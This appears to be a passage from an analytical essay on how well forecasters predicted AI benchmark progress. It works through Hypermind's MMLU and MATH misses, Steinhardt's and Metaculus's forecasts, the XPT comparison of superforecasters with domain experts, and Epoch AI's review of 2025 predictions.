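Hypermind limited the width of each forecaster's curve, which may explain why the 2022 result fell outside the crowd's 90% interval. Forecasters who were less certain than the limit allowed had to submit a curve that overstated their confidence. In his notes on the MMLU question, Lifland asked "Why is the max SD so low???", referring to the standard deviation, a measure of the curve's width.

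Suppose the crowd's distribution was a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, with its middle at 57.1%. Its 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. For the interval to include 67.5%, the standard deviation σ had to satisfy

1.645σ ≥ 67.5 − 57.1, so σ ≥ 6.3 points.

Nobody seems to have published the limit for this question. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that the limit alone put the result outside his interval, and that the same might be true of the crowd. The crowd's curve could be a little wider than his, though. If Hypermind averaged the forecasters' curves, disagreement between them widened the combined one. For example, if each curve had a standard deviation of 4 points and their centers varied with a standard deviation of 5, the combined standard deviation would be √(4² + 5²) = 6.4 points, which is just enough.

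Even then, the crowd would have given a score of 67.5% or more only a 5% chance. The limit applied to the width of the curve, so it doesn't explain why the middle was 10.4 points too low. It also doesn't explain the contest's biggest miss, on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the crowd forecast 12.7% and the record reached 50.3%. Lifland hadn't used the full width available there, and he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have drawn any curve he wanted.

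### Pay and skill

A forecaster could expect about $20 for each yearly question, too little to pay for much research. Another forecast gives partial evidence on whether more money would have helped. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. Its members used software that did not restrict their curves. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%, which Google reached in June 2022.

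A selected group of forecasters, with better pay and the freedom to choose how wide to make their forecasts, still made a large error on MATH. This is weaker evidence about MMLU, where progress was steadier. It also isn't fully independent of the Hypermind evidence, because Lifland belonged to Samotsvety.

Prize money did not obviously help on Metaculus either. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters did worse in a paid AI tournament than on the site's other questions with numerical answers. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 across the site (higher is better). The tournament's questions may have been harder, though.

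*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the Hypermind forecasters "professional superforecasters", although the contest was open to anyone. Lifland's results suggest that even forecasters who fit that description might not have done well. He ranked ninth on Metaculus and first on INFER, another forecasting site, but finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round of the Hypermind contest. That is one person's record over a few questions.

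Years later, Steinhardt wrote that the Hypermind forecasters had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or else had not tried hard enough, but that some very good forecasters who specialised in AI had been surprised too. Someone who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT also thought the Hypermind crowd was less informed. This participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Anyone obliged to keep that result secret could not properly have used it to correct the crowd.

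### How fast new tests fall

Lifland reviewed his own forecasts in 2022 and named two mistakes that applied to both MMLU and MATH. He had underestimated how many easy improvements remained and how likely researchers were to find them after GPT-3 drew so much interest to language models. Chinchilla's gain over Gopher fits this well. He had also paid too little attention to how quickly models master new language tests. He noted that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE in about a year and a half. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best score on it rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

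These examples justified giving more weight to high scores, but a central forecast based on them would have been too high. MMLU came out in 2020, so at SuperGLUE's pace models would have reached the expert estimate by mid-2022 at the latest. No model did so until December 2023.

Earlier MMLU scores gave forecasters in 2021 little warning of how fast the record would rise. GPT-3 scored 43.9% few-shot in July 2020, and UnifiedQA scored 48.9% in October 2020. No eligible model is known to have beaten UnifiedQA before the contest opened, about thirteen months after GPT-3's result. At that pace of 5 points in thirteen months, the record would have reached just under 53% by June 2022. The crowd forecast 57.1%, so it had already allowed for some acceleration.

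By the summer of 2022 the forecasters had much better data. Between few-shot GPT-3 in July 2020 and Chinchilla in March 2022, the score had risen 23.6 points in twenty months, or about 1.2 points a month. Continuing that line for fifteen more months gives about 85% for June 2023, within two points of GPT-4's score. The crowd forecast 72.5%, and because a straight line would have been so much closer, this second miss is harder to excuse than the first. The line couldn't have worked for much longer, since it would have reached 99% in 2024 and the test has a maximum of 100%.

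### Old forecasts and the displayed record

Hypermind's figure for 2023 may still have included forecasts from 2021 that people had never revised, which could help explain why it was too low. The participant who had stayed out of the MMLU question suggested this after the result. Nobody seems to have answered the suggestion, but the crowd's MATH forecast gives a rough idea of how much old forecasts could matter.

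Treat the crowd's figure as an average, and suppose the unrevised forecasts averaged 63.4%, as the whole crowd's had in 2021. For the revised ones to average 82%, Steinhardt's own median that summer, the unrevised share *s* must satisfy

63.4s + 82(1 − s) = 72.5,

which makes *s* about 51%. On MATH, however, Hypermind's figure for 2023 had jumped from 21% to 64.1% after the first year's result. If the revised MATH forecasts averaged 74%, the Metaculus median at the time, only about 19% could have been out of date. The same share on MMLU would put the average of the revised forecasts at about 75%.

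On these assumptions, old forecasts explain 2 or 3 points of the 13.9-point miss. They could explain more if fewer people than assumed revised their MMLU forecasts, which is possible because the 2022 result on MATH was much more surprising.

The same participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record beside the question, and suspected that this led uninformed forecasters to predict scores close to it. This is plausible, because the revised forecast was only 5.0 points above the record, but a belief that progress would slow could have produced the same forecast. A lack of public information is a weaker explanation, because the question stayed open for four weeks after Steinhardt published a much higher forecast with his reasons.

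### What Steinhardt and Metaculus predicted

Steinhardt made that forecast with his research group in a one-hour exercise in July 2022. He treated 74.2%, the score implied by combining Chinchilla and Minerva, as roughly the current state of the art. He then estimated the coming year's progress in two ways.

His first estimate extended the trend of 1.2 points a month. Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after large early gains, but he thought MMLU was already past that stage, so he cut the pace by only a quarter. That gave 1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points and a score of 85%. His second estimate came from a list of available improvements, which he thought might add 5 points, for a score of 79.2%. He leaned towards 83%.

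He also allowed for a year in which nobody published a better general language model. He counted six record-setting models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of none in a year is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18.

In that case he expected the score to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. This lowered his median slightly, to 82%, and he put the middle half of his distribution between 77% and 89%.

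GPT-4's 86.4% was at the 66th percentile of his forecast, so he had given about a one-in-three chance to a higher score. His starting point of 74.2% helped him. Adding a full year of progress to that figure was generous, because nobody had built the combined model. The same trend calculation from the actual record gives 78.3%, which is still closer to the result than Hypermind's 72.5%.

Steinhardt was right mostly for the reasons he had given. He had expected the gains to come from general improvements to language models, with no special effort on MMLU, and GPT-4 fits that description. GPT-4 may also have combined the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, as he had thought likely, though its training data is secret. He had also listed better chain-of-thought prompting and, with a 20% chance, retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering. OpenAI used neither for the 86.4% score.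 Steinhardt concluded that he had probably underrated scaling a little and should remember that larger models usually get more training data.

On MATH, his median for 2023 was 73% and the result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents both results as further cases of underestimated progress, but he slightly overestimated progress on MATH.

The Metaculus forecast for 2023, made under the same rules, was only a little higher than Steinhardt's, so he saw no need to adjust his own. He later judged the Metaculus forecast slightly better. Metaculus now shows a final median of 86.6% from 45 forecasters, but that figure almost certainly dates from after GPT-4's release, so it isn't evidence of foresight.

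### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

The XPT allows a direct comparison between generalist superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. On all four AI questions below, the domain experts gave the eventual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

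| AI question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The institute's summary doesn't include the MMLU score or the date that its percentages refer to. Steinhardt wrote that the tournament's questions were about 2024 and 2030, so the resolved question should be the one for 2024. The percentages are probably the chances that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one.

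In August 2023, Metaculus had a median of 90.2% for 2024 and gave a 50% chance that the score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been close to 90%. A probability of 7.2% fits a result slightly below that percentile, so the institute may have counted a lower score than the 91.7% that Hypermind's rules seem to require. It may also have combined the individual forecasts differently.

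Steinhardt attributes the gap partly to superforecasters not following the field. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th-percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed Minerva's jump to 50.3%. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. Forecasters in the later stage knew about it, and at least one cited Steinhardt's first review as a warning against underestimating progress.

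The superforecasters' difficulty was specific to AI. Across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. But the straight line through the MMLU scores would also have beaten most people's forecasts in 2022.

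These results changed Steinhardt's view of experts. In 2022 he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind. His evidence was mostly informal, including a remark to his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. By 2023 he ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. He suggested that experts think harder when they have to write down a number, and that those who volunteer forecasts may be better informed than their colleagues. *The AI Risk Spectrum* still repeats his earlier view that experts were further off than forecasters.

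### Are AI forecasts generally too low?

The first year of the Hypermind contest already had an error in the other direction.

| Benchmark, June 2022 | Crowd forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The crowd overestimated how well models would resist the altered images. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than ability.

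The size of the MATH error was also partly due to luck. Minerva came out on the day of the deadline, and the record before it was about 7%. If Google had released it a day later, the crowd's forecast would have been too high instead of too low. The MMLU result depended less on timing, because Chinchilla had been public for three months.

Prieto's analysis covers many more questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of those 69, Prieto checked where the true answer fell in the crowd's distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and the full set was consistent with an even spread.

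However, errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall figure. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that all the non-benchmark questions were good measures of AI progress. For example, some concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The benchmark results are the relevant comparison for the MMLU forecasts, and those forecasts were too low, as Hypermind's were.

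More recent forecasts look better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
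| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecast was wrong partly because people judged the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate from its past trend, much as the Hypermind crowd had done with MMLU in 2022.

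The respondents were far from a typical crowd. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People who expect that are less likely to guess too low, so their accuracy doesn't show that generalists have caught up.

Some of them also benefited from forecasting late, when more evidence was available. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the FrontierMath forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% from those made after it. The previous record was 2%. The median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024.
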